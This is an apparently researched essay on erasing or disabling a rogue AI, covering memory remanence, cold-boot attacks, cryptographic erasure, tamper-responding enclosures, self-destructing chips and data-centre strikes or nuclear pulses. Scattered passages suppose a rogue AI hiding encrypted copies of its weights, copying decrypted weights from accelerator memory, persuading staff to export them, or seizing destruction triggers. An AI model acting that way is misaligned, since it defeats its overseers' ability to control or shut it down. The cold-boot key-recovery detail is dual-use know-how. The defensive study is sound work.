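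The accelerators that run large models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips in the same package as the processor. *Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors* (Kwon, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes stacks of four or eight chips, each 50 micrometres thick, joined by vertical wires through the silicon. The cells are ordinary DRAM cells and leak charge in the same way. In HBM2, an older generation, the controller sends a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds on average, so each cell is refreshed about once every 32 milliseconds, according to *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

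A power cut stops the refreshing, so the charged cells drain until they match the empty ones. The old data can then no longer be read from the charge in the cells. This is a form of randomisation, even though the chip stays whole. It resembles a Landauer reset more than scrambling, because each cell ends in a fixed state whatever it held before, and the entropy rises in the surrounding silicon.

Processors also contain static random-access memory (SRAM), whose cells are small loops of transistors that hold each other in one of two states. SRAM needs constant power but no refreshing. It is fast but takes up a lot of space on the chip, so designers use it mainly for caches. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, for example, has 80 GB of HBM but only 50 MB of second-level cache. On most accelerators, the weights only pass through SRAM on their way to the arithmetic units.

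### The cold-boot experiments

The refresh period is set at 32 milliseconds so that almost no cell ever fails, but most cells hold their charge far longer. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how much longer in *Lest We Remember* (2008), using six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a pseudorandom pattern, left it without refresh for a set time and counted the wrong bits. Fully decayed memory should have about 50% wrong bits, because half the cells started in the state to which they decay.

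At operating temperatures of 25 to 44 °C, errors were rare at first and then rose quickly. The team reported complete loss after about 2.5 seconds in the machine whose memory decayed fastest and 35 seconds in the slowest. Some data seems to have lasted longer, since their table shows that only 41% of the bits in the oldest machine were wrong after a minute. Newer memory generally decayed faster.

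Cooling greatly slowed the decay. The team chilled the memory to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed gas for cleaning keyboards, then switched the machine off.

| Memory type and year of the computer | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 | 60 s | 41% | none |
| DDR, 2001 | 360 s | 50% | none |
| DDR, 2003 | 120 s | 41% | 0.001% |
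| DDR2, 2006 | 80 s | 50% | 0.18% |

In a more extreme test, they moved a module from the 1999 machine into liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C, and found that only 0.17% of its bits were wrong after an hour. They also cite a 1978 experiment in which a DRAM chip cooled with liquid nitrogen lost no data in a week.

Partly decayed memory holds more information than its error rate suggests. Suppose half the charged cells have drained, so that 25% of the bits are wrong. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the formula for unmarked flips would give 0.19 bits of information per recorded bit. But nearly all cells decay towards a known state, so a cell that is still charged is almost certainly right, and this raises the figure to about 0.31. Halderman and colleagues also found that the cells drained in much the same order every time, so someone with the module could learn that order from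 repeated trials. If they knew exactly which cells had drained, they would have 0.5 bits per recorded bit, or 500 GB for a 1 TB model.

The team's main target was encryption keys, which are useless if even one bit is wrong. Guessing the decayed bits soon becomes impractical, since a 256-bit key in which 10% of the 1s have decayed has more than 2^56 candidates. But encryption programs usually save time by storing a longer list of numbers calculated from the key. For a 128-bit key in AES, a widely used cipher, the list has 1,408 bits and works as an error-correcting code. With 15% of the charged bits decayed, the team's program found the key in a fraction of a second, and with 30% decayed it found about half of the keys within 30 seconds. RSA keys, which have a different structure, were harder to recover. For keys made from two 1,024-bit primes, the median time was 4.5 seconds at 4% decay and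 2.5 minutes at 6%.

Weights have no such list stored beside them, although server memory does have check bits that correct isolated errors. But weights can tolerate more damage than a key can. After 40 seconds without power at −50 °C, 2.5 in every 10,000 bits in the 2006 module were wrong. That is slightly below the rate of 3 random errors in 10,000 that the small model OPT-125M usually survived.

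### Newer memory and accelerators

Tests on later generations of DRAM have given mixed results. In 2013 Michael Gruhn and Tilo Müller confirmed most of the 2008 findings on DDR and DDR2 memory but could not reproduce the attack on DDR3. Other researchers later succeeded with DDR3 and DDR4 after learning to undo the scrambling that newer memory controllers apply to data. The survey *Memory Under Siege* (2025) still lists cold-boot attacks as a concern for modern systems.

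No one appears to have published a measurement of how long HBM, or any other accelerator memory, keeps data after a power cut. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) lists three earlier studies of real HBM chips, covering random bit errors, reduced voltage, and loss of charge at different temperatures.

Kwon and colleagues' study of charge loss comes closest to a power-cut test. To estimate temperatures inside an HBM2 stack, they slowed its refresh and counted the errors, keeping the power on throughout. At 70 °C, the first four errors appeared when each cell went half a second between refreshes, about 16 times the normal period. At two seconds there were 37,837 errors, less than 0.003% of the bits tested. Most HBM2 cells can therefore hold their charge for at least two seconds at that temperature. They may lose it faster in a real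 power cut, because the voltages that keep the transistors shut also collapse.

Reading HBM within those seconds would be harder than moving a memory module between two PCs. The stack is inside the accelerator's package, and Kwon and colleagues note that its direct test port cannot be reached after assembly. Anyone trying to recover the data would probably have to restart the accelerator itself, and its startup routine might overwrite the data. Halderman and colleagues found that high-end computers supporting error-correcting memory often cleared their memory at startup, with no option to prevent this. An H100 holds 80 GB, so recovering a 1 TB model this way would mean restarting and reading at least 13 of them before the data faded.

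Halting the program without cutting the power is a much less reliable way to erase its data. Without special privileges on the computer, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, recovered data that programs such as Google Chrome and Adobe Reader had left in GPU memory after closing. Newer drivers may clear memory between users, but the experiment shows that ending a process does not by itself remove its data.

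### SRAM in the cold

Many tamper-resistant devices keep their secret keys in SRAM and cut its power when someone opens the case. Security engineers have long worried that chilling the SRAM could preserve the keys after the power is cut, and for years designers assumed that this danger began below −20 °C. Skorobogatov (2002) tested this assumption on eight chips made between 1987 and 2000 in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*. He wrote all 0s or all 1s to each chip, removed the power for a chosen time and counted the bits that had kept their values.

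In Skorobogatov's tests at room temperature, chips kept data for 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds when he connected the supply pin to ground, and for 37 milliseconds to 13.1 seconds when he left it disconnected. Chips that drew less current kept data longer, presumably because they leaked less. Cooling greatly increased these times, and in *Hardware Security* he gives a maximum of about ten hours. Even two versions of the same chip could differ widely, so he advised designers to test samples rather than rely on a temperature threshold.

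Skorobogatov set his safety standard for encryption keys. He calculated that 10,000 fast computers could recover a 128-bit key in six hours if 10% of its bits were wrong, but would need more than a million years if 20% were wrong. A designer should therefore wait until at least 20% of the cells have failed. That standard would be far too weak for a model's weights, because memory with 20% of its bits wrong, in unknown places, still holds 0.28 bits of information per recorded bit.

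SRAM inside current processors seems to lose its data faster. *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, by Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, reports almost complete retention for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C in tests of both separate chips and SRAM built into other chips. According to *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), on-chip SRAM keeps very little after a brief power loss, even at very low temperatures. But an attack called Voltboot can preserve all of the data by holding a steady voltage on the chip's supply pin while the rest of the device restarts.

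A power cut must therefore be complete. In *Chypothermia* (2026), Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues poured liquid nitrogen on programmable chips, which stopped their clocks but left the data in their registers intact. They also built on an earlier attack that roughly halves the supply voltage. In both cases the chip stops working and looks dead, but it still has enough power to hold its data. The same might happen by accident in a server switched off at the front panel but left on standby power.

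### Traces of data that stays in place

Data that stays in one memory location for a long time can leave a physical mark that outlasts the charge. When an SRAM cell powers up, small differences between its transistors determine whether it settles at 0 or 1. Holding one value for months ages some of the transistors more than others, which changes the value the cell tends to settle at. Someone who later switches the chip on can look for the old data in its startup pattern. Halderman and colleagues cite Gutmann's advice not to keep keys in one memory location for more than several minutes.

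Weights are more likely to leave an imprint than an agent's running state, because they can stay at the same HBM addresses for as long as the server runs, while the running state changes constantly. But HBM is DRAM, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that imprinted data can be recovered from modern DRAM. Imprinting is better established in the caches, but there new data replaces the weights many times a second.

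A faint imprint could still matter for a widely used model, because many servers hold the same weights. Suppose a recoverer could guess each bit correctly only 56% of the time from one server's memory. A majority vote over 1,000 servers would then get fewer than one bit in 10,000 wrong, provided that the errors were independent between servers and the recoverer knew how the weights were arranged in each server's memory. This is speculative, since no one has measured an imprint of this kind, but the possibility gives a defender who fears Merkle's recoverer a reason to melt the memory as well as the drives.

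### Why the model survives

All this matters less for a deployed model, because its weights in memory are only a copy of a file in storage. At 10 GB per second, a server can reload a 1 TB model in under two minutes. Cutting the power also leaves checkpoints and backups at other sites intact.

Even the copy in memory may survive a cut in grid power, because data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators. The batteries usually hold enough charge to run the servers for a few minutes, and the generators take over before that charge runs out. The batteries also give software time to save the contents of memory. A server with eight accelerators, each with 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory, has 1.1 TB in total, and at 20 GB per second it could write all of that to its own drives in less than a minute.

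The equipment itself also stores smaller amounts of energy. Many data-centre flash drives contain capacitors that let them finish writing after the supply fails. Some server memory modules use a battery or large capacitor to copy their entire contents to built-in flash. Anyone who wants to clear the memory has to cut the power between the backup batteries and the machines, then check for components like these.

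Training is the main exception, because the newest weights exist only in accelerator memory until the software saves the next checkpoint. If it saves one every hour, a sudden power cut destroys up to an hour of training. This would eliminate a dangerous model only if it became dangerous after the last checkpoint, and repeating the same training would probably produce a dangerous model again.

### What a power cut destroys

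A sudden power cut destroys an agent's unsaved running state. The intermediate results can fill many gigabytes, but the server can recompute them from the weights and the text in the model's context window. Nobody can replace the text, but it is small, at about 4 MB per million tokens. If the agent's software saves the text once a minute and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a power cut destroys at most 3,000 tokens, or several pages.

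The loss matters more when an agent has kept something important out of its files, such as a half-finished plan, a password, or a list of the machines where it has hidden copies. If the AI in Gruetzemacher's scenario had kept the passwords to its scattered weights only in memory, a power cut would have made the pieces impossible to reassemble. A power cut also destroys a copy that an intruding AI runs on someone else's computer without saving the weights there, and the AI would have to send the weights again.

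Defenders may also want to copy an agent's memory before destroying it. The memory can show which accounts the agent has used and where it has sent its weights, and investigators need both to find the remaining copies of the agent. If defenders can first cut the agent off from every network, copying its memory before switching off the power may be worth the delay. If the agent is still sending its weights elsewhere, they could reach another machine with each minute of delay.

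## Erasable keys and chips that destroy themselves

Working memory clears soon after the power goes off, but someone has to erase stored weights, perhaps in a hurry. The United States has twice lost large amounts of secret material because a crew could not destroy it in time. Official investigators later worked out in detail what went wrong.

### Two hurried attempts

In January 1968 North Korean forces captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, off Wonsan. According to the NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the crew spent 20 to 40 minutes destroying secret material before the North Koreans boarded. An order to prepare had come fairly early, but the crew started destroying material only when the attackers opened fire. They burned papers in two or three rubbish bins and stuffed others into weighted bags, then used laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran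 out. They threw only one bag overboard. The NSA estimated that North Korea obtained 50% to 80% of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how many torn pages the captors could piece together.

The crew did even worse with the equipment. They had only a few axes and sledgehammers in a cramped room. Smashing the front panels jammed the machines in their racks, so the crew couldn't pull them out to reach the parts inside. The NSA estimated that only about 5% of the equipment was beyond repair or use.

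On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft, whose pilot made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The fullest account is a joint Navy and NSA report that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017). According to its timeline, the aircraft landed 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew left it about 26 minutes later. The crew spent the first minutes after the collision preparing to bail out. One member told The Intercept, in *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), that about 20 minutes of flight remained when they began destroying sensitive material.

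The crew had no shredder, and their fire axe was blunt and too short to swing well. They tore up papers by hand. They also dropped, stamped on and bent laptops, but a laboratory could still read the disks after such damage. They threw most of the cipher keys and two laptops out of a hatch, but China obtained all the data and software on the two most sensitive computers. Haste also caused new problems. The crew disabled their secure radios while they still needed them. When a digital recorder lost power, a tape of Chinese naval communications jammed inside it, and China later returned the recorder without the tape.

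Losing the cipher machines did much less damage than losing the intelligence material, because the machines' designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture some. A captured machine cannot decrypt messages without the key. The EP-3 crew wiped the keys from the machines' memory, and within 15 hours the authorities had replaced every key on board except one for GPS, which had 250,000 users. The investigators rated the cryptographic damage as low. Everyone had relied on the crew to protect or destroy the intelligence computers in time. The investigators considered encryption a promising way to make a captured laptop useless.

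These cases suggest, but don't prove, that erasure has to be designed in. The investigators put most of the blame on poor training, since only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. They also concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft, so better drills might have protected most of the secrets. Drills would help less in a data centre, where staff can't get rid of thousands of drives as quickly.

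Replacing a key also protects only future messages. The Pueblo was still carrying keys from November and December 1967, which the crew should already have destroyed. The NSA warned that the Soviet Union had probably recorded American messages from those months and could decrypt them if North Korea passed on the keys. The same problem applies to encrypted weights. Once somebody has copied the encrypted file, re-encrypting the original with a new key doesn't protect the copy, so the old key has to be destroyed.

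### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key in place of the data. For an AI model, it could work like this:

1. Before anyone saves the weights, a security module generates a random 256-bit key. The module is a small computer in an enclosure that can detect tampering.
2. A cipher such as AES-256 uses the key to turn the weights W into an encrypted file C of about the same size. To anyone without the key, C looks like random bits.
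3. Engineers store and back up C wherever they like, while the key stays in the module.
4. To run the model, the module checks that the accelerators are authorised and sends them the key over a protected link. They decrypt the weights in their own memory.
5. To erase the model, an operator orders the module to overwrite the key, a step that engineers call zeroisation. The module also does this by itself if it detects a break-in.

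The operator has to erase only a 256-bit (32-byte) key instead of 8 × 10^12 bits of encrypted data. This is about 31 billion times fewer bits, and overwriting them takes a tiny fraction of a second. Unlike physical destruction, the method also works on copies that nobody can find. If a rogue AI has hidden encrypted copies on a thousand computers but never obtained the key, destroying the key makes all of them useless at once.

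However, the encrypted file still contains nearly all the information about the model. Anyone with both C and the key K can calculate W exactly, so the uncertainty about W that remains after seeing C cannot exceed the uncertainty about the key:

H(W|C) ≤ H(K) = 256 bits.

Someone trying keys to recover an erased model would recognise the right one, because real weights bunch around zero, whereas a wrong key produces evenly spread random values. If the weights had 10% redundancy, about 2,560 bits of the file, or 320 one-byte weights, would be enough to single out the right key. Cryptographic erasure therefore leaves a model recoverable in principle, but finding the missing 256-bit key would take an enormous search.

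A random key as long as the file, known as a one-time pad, would remove this weakness. Without the pad, C would reveal nothing about W beyond its length. But the pad for a 1 TB model would also be 1 TB, so it would be as hard to destroy as the model.

### Searching for a lost key

A 256-bit key has 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible values. A well-known argument from physics considers the energy needed merely to count through them. If each step of the count erases one bit at 300 K, it must release at least the Landauer bound of 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. The total is

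2^256 × 2.87 × 10^-21 J ≈ 3.3 × 10^56 J.

The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10^44 joules in its ten-billion-year life, so the count would use the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, the computer would still need the lifetime output of nearly 30 billion Suns.

The same argument is much weaker for a 128-bit key. Counting to 2^128 at the Landauer bound takes about 10^18 joules, roughly the electricity the world uses in three days. Real computers are far less efficient. At a billionth of a joule per guess, trying every 128-bit key would take the Sun's entire output for about 15 minutes. A 128-bit key is therefore safe because of engineering limits, which could change, whereas a 256-bit key has a very large margin even against an ideal conventional computer.

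Reversible computing, which never discards information, is not subject to the energy limit. Counting is easy to do reversibly because each number determines the one before it. But a reversible search would still have to go through the keys, and a trillion machines each trying a trillion keys per second would need almost 4 × 10^45 years to try them all.

A quantum computer could take far fewer steps by using Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996. The algorithm finds one key among N in about √N steps, so a 256-bit key would take about 2^128. Each step includes a full run of the cipher, and the steps must be done one after another. At a billion steps per second, one machine would need about 10^22 years. Splitting the search among several machines helps less than it does with ordinary computers, since 10,000 quantum computers would finish only 100 times sooner than one.

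A recoverer would do better to look for a way around the search, such as a flaw in the cipher. The best published attack on full AES-256 in normal use, from 2011, is only about three times faster than trying every key. But nobody has proved that AES is secure, and a recoverer can keep the encrypted file for decades while mathematicians look for a better attack. Merkle's stories about ciphers that people wrongly trusted apply here as well.

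The physical limits on counting to 2^256 don't protect the data if the module generated a weak key, because an attacker may have far fewer keys to try. From 2006 to 2008, a programming error in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, left its key generator with only 32,768 possible results for each common type and size of key. A 2,048-bit key from that generator looked strong, but anyone who knew about the error could try every possibility on a laptop.

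### Copies that the key doesn't protect

The most serious weakness of erasable keys is that the weights must sit decrypted in accelerator memory whenever the model runs, because accelerators can't compute on encrypted weights at a practical speed. A rogue AI that gains control of the server's software might copy the weights from there, and could then encrypt its copy with its own key. Destroying the original key would not affect that copy.

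Some accelerators can shield their memory from the rest of the server, a feature called confidential computing. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's version for the H100 did not support work spread over several accelerators, which a trillion-weight model requires, though the company planned to add this in a later generation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that all traffic between accelerators be encrypted, and estimate that this would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. Even then, the protection would fail if the AI could persuade an authorised person to export the weights.

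Backup keys are a second weakness, because a developer who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model won't want its survival to depend on a single module. Every backup key is another object that defenders must find and destroy, and they may not know who has copied it. The NSA judged the loss of the Pueblo's cipher machines almost harmless because North Korea didn't have current keys. The agency didn't know that John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union a few months before the capture. His spy ring continued until 1985.

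Erasing the key also leaves any copies made before encryption began readable. Engineers may have saved early checkpoints unencrypted, or sent the weights to an outside tester. Even on a single flash drive, readable data can survive in spare blocks after the owner turns encryption on. The 2014 edition of the US sanitisation guide warned against relying on cryptographic erasure when sensitive data had been stored on the device before encryption was turned on.

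Faulty firmware can make the encryption worthless. In 2018 Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel examined several solid-state drives that encrypted their own data. They could recover all the data on many models without the password or any other secret, often because the password had no mathematical connection to the encryption key. On one model, an unprotected copy of the key could remain after the owner set a password, because the drive had written the protected version to a different block. A drive with that fault could report that it had deleted its key while still holding a copy.

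Cryptographic erasure is most dependable when developers have encrypted a model's weights since the start of training and have run the model only on hardware that hides the decrypted weights from the software running on it. Few current models are likely to meet both conditions, because developers move weights between systems for training, testing and serving.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

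A module that holds the only key has to erase it before an intruder can read it. Petrie and colleagues point out that manufacturers have put security chips in protective enclosures for more than 20 years. A typical enclosure is surrounded by a fine wire mesh, and drilling or cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature, including those caused by chilling the memory to preserve a key. A battery powers the sensors when the module is unplugged, and if the battery fails too, the module erases its key.

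Petrie and colleagues name IBM and Private Machines as sellers of such devices, certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-3, the highest level of the US standard for cryptographic modules. They judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to get past, but they don't know whether a state could do it.

One proposal would put AI accelerators in tamper-detecting enclosures so that countries can enforce agreements about AI. A separate secure processor beside each accelerator would control what goes in and out and block work that broke the agreed rules. It could also ensure that only approved chips could decrypt a given model. If someone broke into the enclosure, the system would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses spread through its circuits.

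Accelerators are harder to enclose than security chips because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that if the heat from a 700-watt chip had to pass through 2 cm of copper, the chip would run about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the case. The difference would be about 85 °C for a chip of the same size that used twice the power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists the fast data links between accelerators as a difficulty, because each one needs an opening in the enclosure.

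A larger enclosure would avoid some of these openings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers enclosures that hold anything from a single chip to many accelerators in a rack, or more. But accelerators often fail, and technicians can't easily replace one inside a sealed rack. An intruder who defeated the rack's enclosure would also gain access to everything inside it.

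Another design, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), needs no battery. The enclosure's own physical irregularities generate the key, so the module never has to store it while switched off. Drilling into the enclosure changes them, and the module can no longer produce the same key. This avoids relying on an erasure circuit, which an intruder could freeze or disable. The design gives less protection to a key that is in use during an attack.

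Ansari rates off-switches built into AI chips as technically plausible, but they still need research and have no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. He also argues that governable chips don't need perfect protection, because a state with an advanced laboratory might defeat one chip but would find it too expensive to attack thousands individually. That argument is convincing for a treaty that limits computing power, but not for a module that holds the key to a dangerous model, because someone trying to recover the key has to succeed only once.

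### Chips that break themselves

Disabling or smashing an accelerator denies hardware to a rogue AI but does little to erase its weights, which are stored elsewhere. Physical self-destruction is more useful for destroying secrets that a chip retains without power, such as identity keys that the manufacturer permanently sets in tiny fuses. In January 2025 the computer maker Raspberry Pi announced that the security firm IOActive had read such secret bits from a Raspberry Pi microcontroller by imaging them with an ion beam.

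Research on vanishing electronics began with medical and military uses in mind. In 2012 John Rogers and colleagues reported thin silicon circuits that dissolve in water, with temporary medical implants as one possible use. The US defence research agency DARPA then funded work on devices that an enemy could not use if soldiers left them behind. In 2015 researchers at PARC, a Xerox company, demonstrated a chip on highly stressed glass that broke into small fragments on command. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites other experiments in which high voltage, released acid or an expanding material ruined the chip.

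Most of these methods break a chip into pieces or disable it, and data in flash memory could survive either. Dissolving the memory cells would be much more thorough, but it may be slow, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it on the dense storage chips that would hold a model.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, describes the most direct test on AI hardware. The engineer who gave the talk argued that physically destroying an accelerator gives a stronger guarantee than wiping its keys, because an adversary with unlimited time might still extract secrets from an intact chip. Licensed specialists set off small explosive charges against Nvidia P100 accelerators, a model from 2016, in eight tests with different arrangements.

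Four tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. A small charge can therefore pulverise an accelerator chip, but it can also fail. These results don't support the presentation's claim that the method is reliable and ready for immediate use. The engineer lists each arrangement only once, so nobody can estimate how often the successful ones would work. He doesn't describe any test with a tamper sensor or in a working server, or any attempt to recover data from the fragments, and he leaves safe containment to future work.

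Fuses are a less dangerous way to disable an accelerator. Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that add no serious new safety hazards. They suggest spreading thousands or millions of one-time fuses through a chip so that its arithmetic circuits stop working once the fuses change state. They leave open whether an automated ion beam could repair the fuses cheaply, but repairing the accelerator would not restore a key that the module had already erased.

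### False alarms and hijacked triggers

A destruction mechanism has to work when it is needed and never go off by accident. If a company has 100,000 protected accelerators, and each has a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the company will have about 100 false alarms a year. If each one blew the fuses in a $30,000 accelerator, the company would lose $3 million a year, or 0.1% of the value of the hardware, which might be acceptable. If each accelerator contained an explosive charge instead, the same rate would mean about two accidental detonations a week in buildings where people work.

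False alarms might also come in groups. If cooling fails in a data hall, thousands of accelerators heat up together, and their temperature sensors might all signal an attack. Petrie and colleagues warn that the high temperatures of GPUs may disrupt the calibration of tamper sensors. They call for thorough testing of the false-alarm rate but don't give a figure for it.

The main harm from erasing a model's key in a false alarm is losing the model. Backups reduce that risk but make deliberate erasure less certain. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, reduces both problems. It splits a key into several shares so that, for example, any three out of five can rebuild it, while two reveal nothing about it.

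Suppose each module has a 1% chance per year of losing its contents by accident, and a 1% chance of failing to erase them when ordered. If the modules fail independently and nobody replaces them during the year, the risks are:

| Arrangement | Accidental loss of the key in a year | Deliberate erasure fails |
|---|---|---|
| One module with the key | 1% | 1% |
| Three modules, each with the whole key | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3% |
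| Five modules with one share each, any three of which rebuild the key | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

The last arrangement is clearly the best, but its figures are too optimistic if all five modules have the same faulty firmware. The shares also have to be combined before the model can run, and the rebuilt key is then a single target.

An attacker might also set off the mechanism on purpose. Petrie and colleagues list as a design constraint that nobody should be able to do this at scale. Someone who could send a false destruction command to every accelerator in a country could wreck its AI industry without a physical attack. A rogue AI that controlled the command could use it, or threaten to use it, against the computers its opponents needed. A sensor that responds only to a physical break-in is much safer in this respect because an attacker has to reach each machine, but defenders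 would have to do so too.

Requiring several parties to approve a command makes hijacking harder, but it also slows legitimate use and lets an attacker block erasure by cutting off or bribing enough of those parties. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it would give whoever controls it a single point of leverage over them. Some proposals would spread the authority among several countries, but he notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

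Accelerators could instead stop unless they regularly received a new licence. Blocking the signal would then shut them down rather than keep them running. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example interval between licences, which is far too long for an emergency. Shorter intervals would stop a rogue AI sooner, but would also cause more shutdowns when the licensing system failed. In a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, an accelerator with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. This would slow a rogue AI drastically, and a new licence could undo a mistaken slowdown.

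Accelerators therefore seldom need an irreversible trigger. For keys it is unavoidable, because a deleted key that someone can restore has not erased anything.

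## Destroying or disabling whole data centres

Erasable keys and self-destructing chips have to be in place before an emergency, and few data centres have either. Some writers have therefore proposed destroying or disabling the whole building from outside, by bombing it, damaging its electronics with a nuclear burst or cutting off its electricity. Nearly all of these proposals are meant to stop an AI or deny it hardware, and would erase its weights only by luck. Data centres have already burned down and been attacked by drones, and those cases are better evidence than theory of how much data survives.

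### Airstrikes and sabotage

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal in a March 2023 essay in Time magazine. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, he wanted member countries to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. When critics accused him of encouraging violence, he replied that he meant force used by states under a treaty. He said everyone would know the rule in advance, so any country could avoid a strike by not building the cluster.

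*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if it believes the rival is about to gain overwhelming power from AI. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to race. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from covert tampering with a training run to cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and then to physical strikes.

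Critics of both proposals worry most about escalation, since a nuclear-armed state might treat the bombing of its data centre as the start of a war. Yudkowsky answers that an unchecked race would kill everyone, which would be worse than a nuclear war. This argument convinces only people who share his estimate of the danger. A government that put the chance of catastrophe from a particular cluster at 1% might reasonably refuse to risk a war over it.

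Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that states could begin with covert, limited sabotage and make clear beforehand what would provoke a stronger response. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an enemy has launched its missiles, and a launch is hard to mistake. Their scheme requires a state to attack first, relying on intelligence about how close a software project is to success.

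A strike would also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI. Large data centres have staff on site around the clock, and many run services for hospitals, banks and governments. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building AI data centres far from cities. That would protect people living nearby, but not the customers of a cloud provider that runs AI and ordinary services in the same buildings.

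Both proposals aim to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and a strike before training finished would leave no finished weights to erase. A later strike would be much less useful, because explosions mostly fragment storage media, and only the parts that then burn hot enough lose their data. Checkpoints kept at other sites would also survive.

### RAND's study of a nuclear pulse

Bombing can't eliminate an AI that has already spread to thousands of places. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, RAND PE-A4361-1) considers three measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would attack the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. The paper leaves out physical strikes on computing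 or power infrastructure because a first look suggested that they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

HEMP is the burst of radio-frequency energy from a nuclear detonation near or above the edge of the atmosphere. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field makes these electrons curve, which produces a very short, intense pulse called E1. A weaker pulse called E2 resembles lightning. The slowest part, E3, can last for minutes and drives currents through long power lines, and these currents may wreck transformers. Vermeer's scenario relies on E1 to damage electronics, and he treats E3's harm mainly as collateral damage.

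The standard benchmark for E1 is a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb does little to raise it. In a short wire, the induced voltage is roughly the field multiplied by the length, so a conductor 1 cm long picks up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more. The simple multiplication stops working for wires much longer than a metre, however, because the pulse rises within a few nanoseconds and light travels only about a metre in that time.

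Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. A windowless building with metal siding provides 20 decibels of shielding, which reduces field strength by a factor of ten, so the same 1 cm conductor would pick up 50 volts inside it. Masonry and concrete shield less, but still significantly. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities, the most likely targets, are among the better-shielded buildings.

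The field also weakens with distance from the point below the burst. Vermeer interprets an earlier study of the American power grid as showing that a burst that produces the peak field on the ground can affect more than a million square kilometres, but that the field exceeds 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 180 km. He estimates that exposing the whole contiguous United States to fields this strong would take 50 to 100 bursts, and that exposing a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

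| Area to expose strongly | Size | Bursts if the circles fitted perfectly | Bursts with the least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 8.1 million km² | 81 | about 98 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million km² | 150 | about 181 |
| All of the world's land | 150 million km² | 1,500 | about 1,810 |

The division is right, but the lower figure for the United States is too small. Fifty bursts of 100,000 km² would cover only 62% of the country. Circles must also overlap to cover a large area, so even the most efficient pattern needs 21% more of them than division alone gives. Strongly exposed zones are less regular than circles, which would raise the number further. However, 100,000 km² is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and anyone who knew where the AI was running would not need to cover empty land.

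The bursts would have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the air and makes the next less effective until the air recovers. Nobody knows how long that takes. A rogue AI might use the delay to move copies of itself out of the areas still to be hit.

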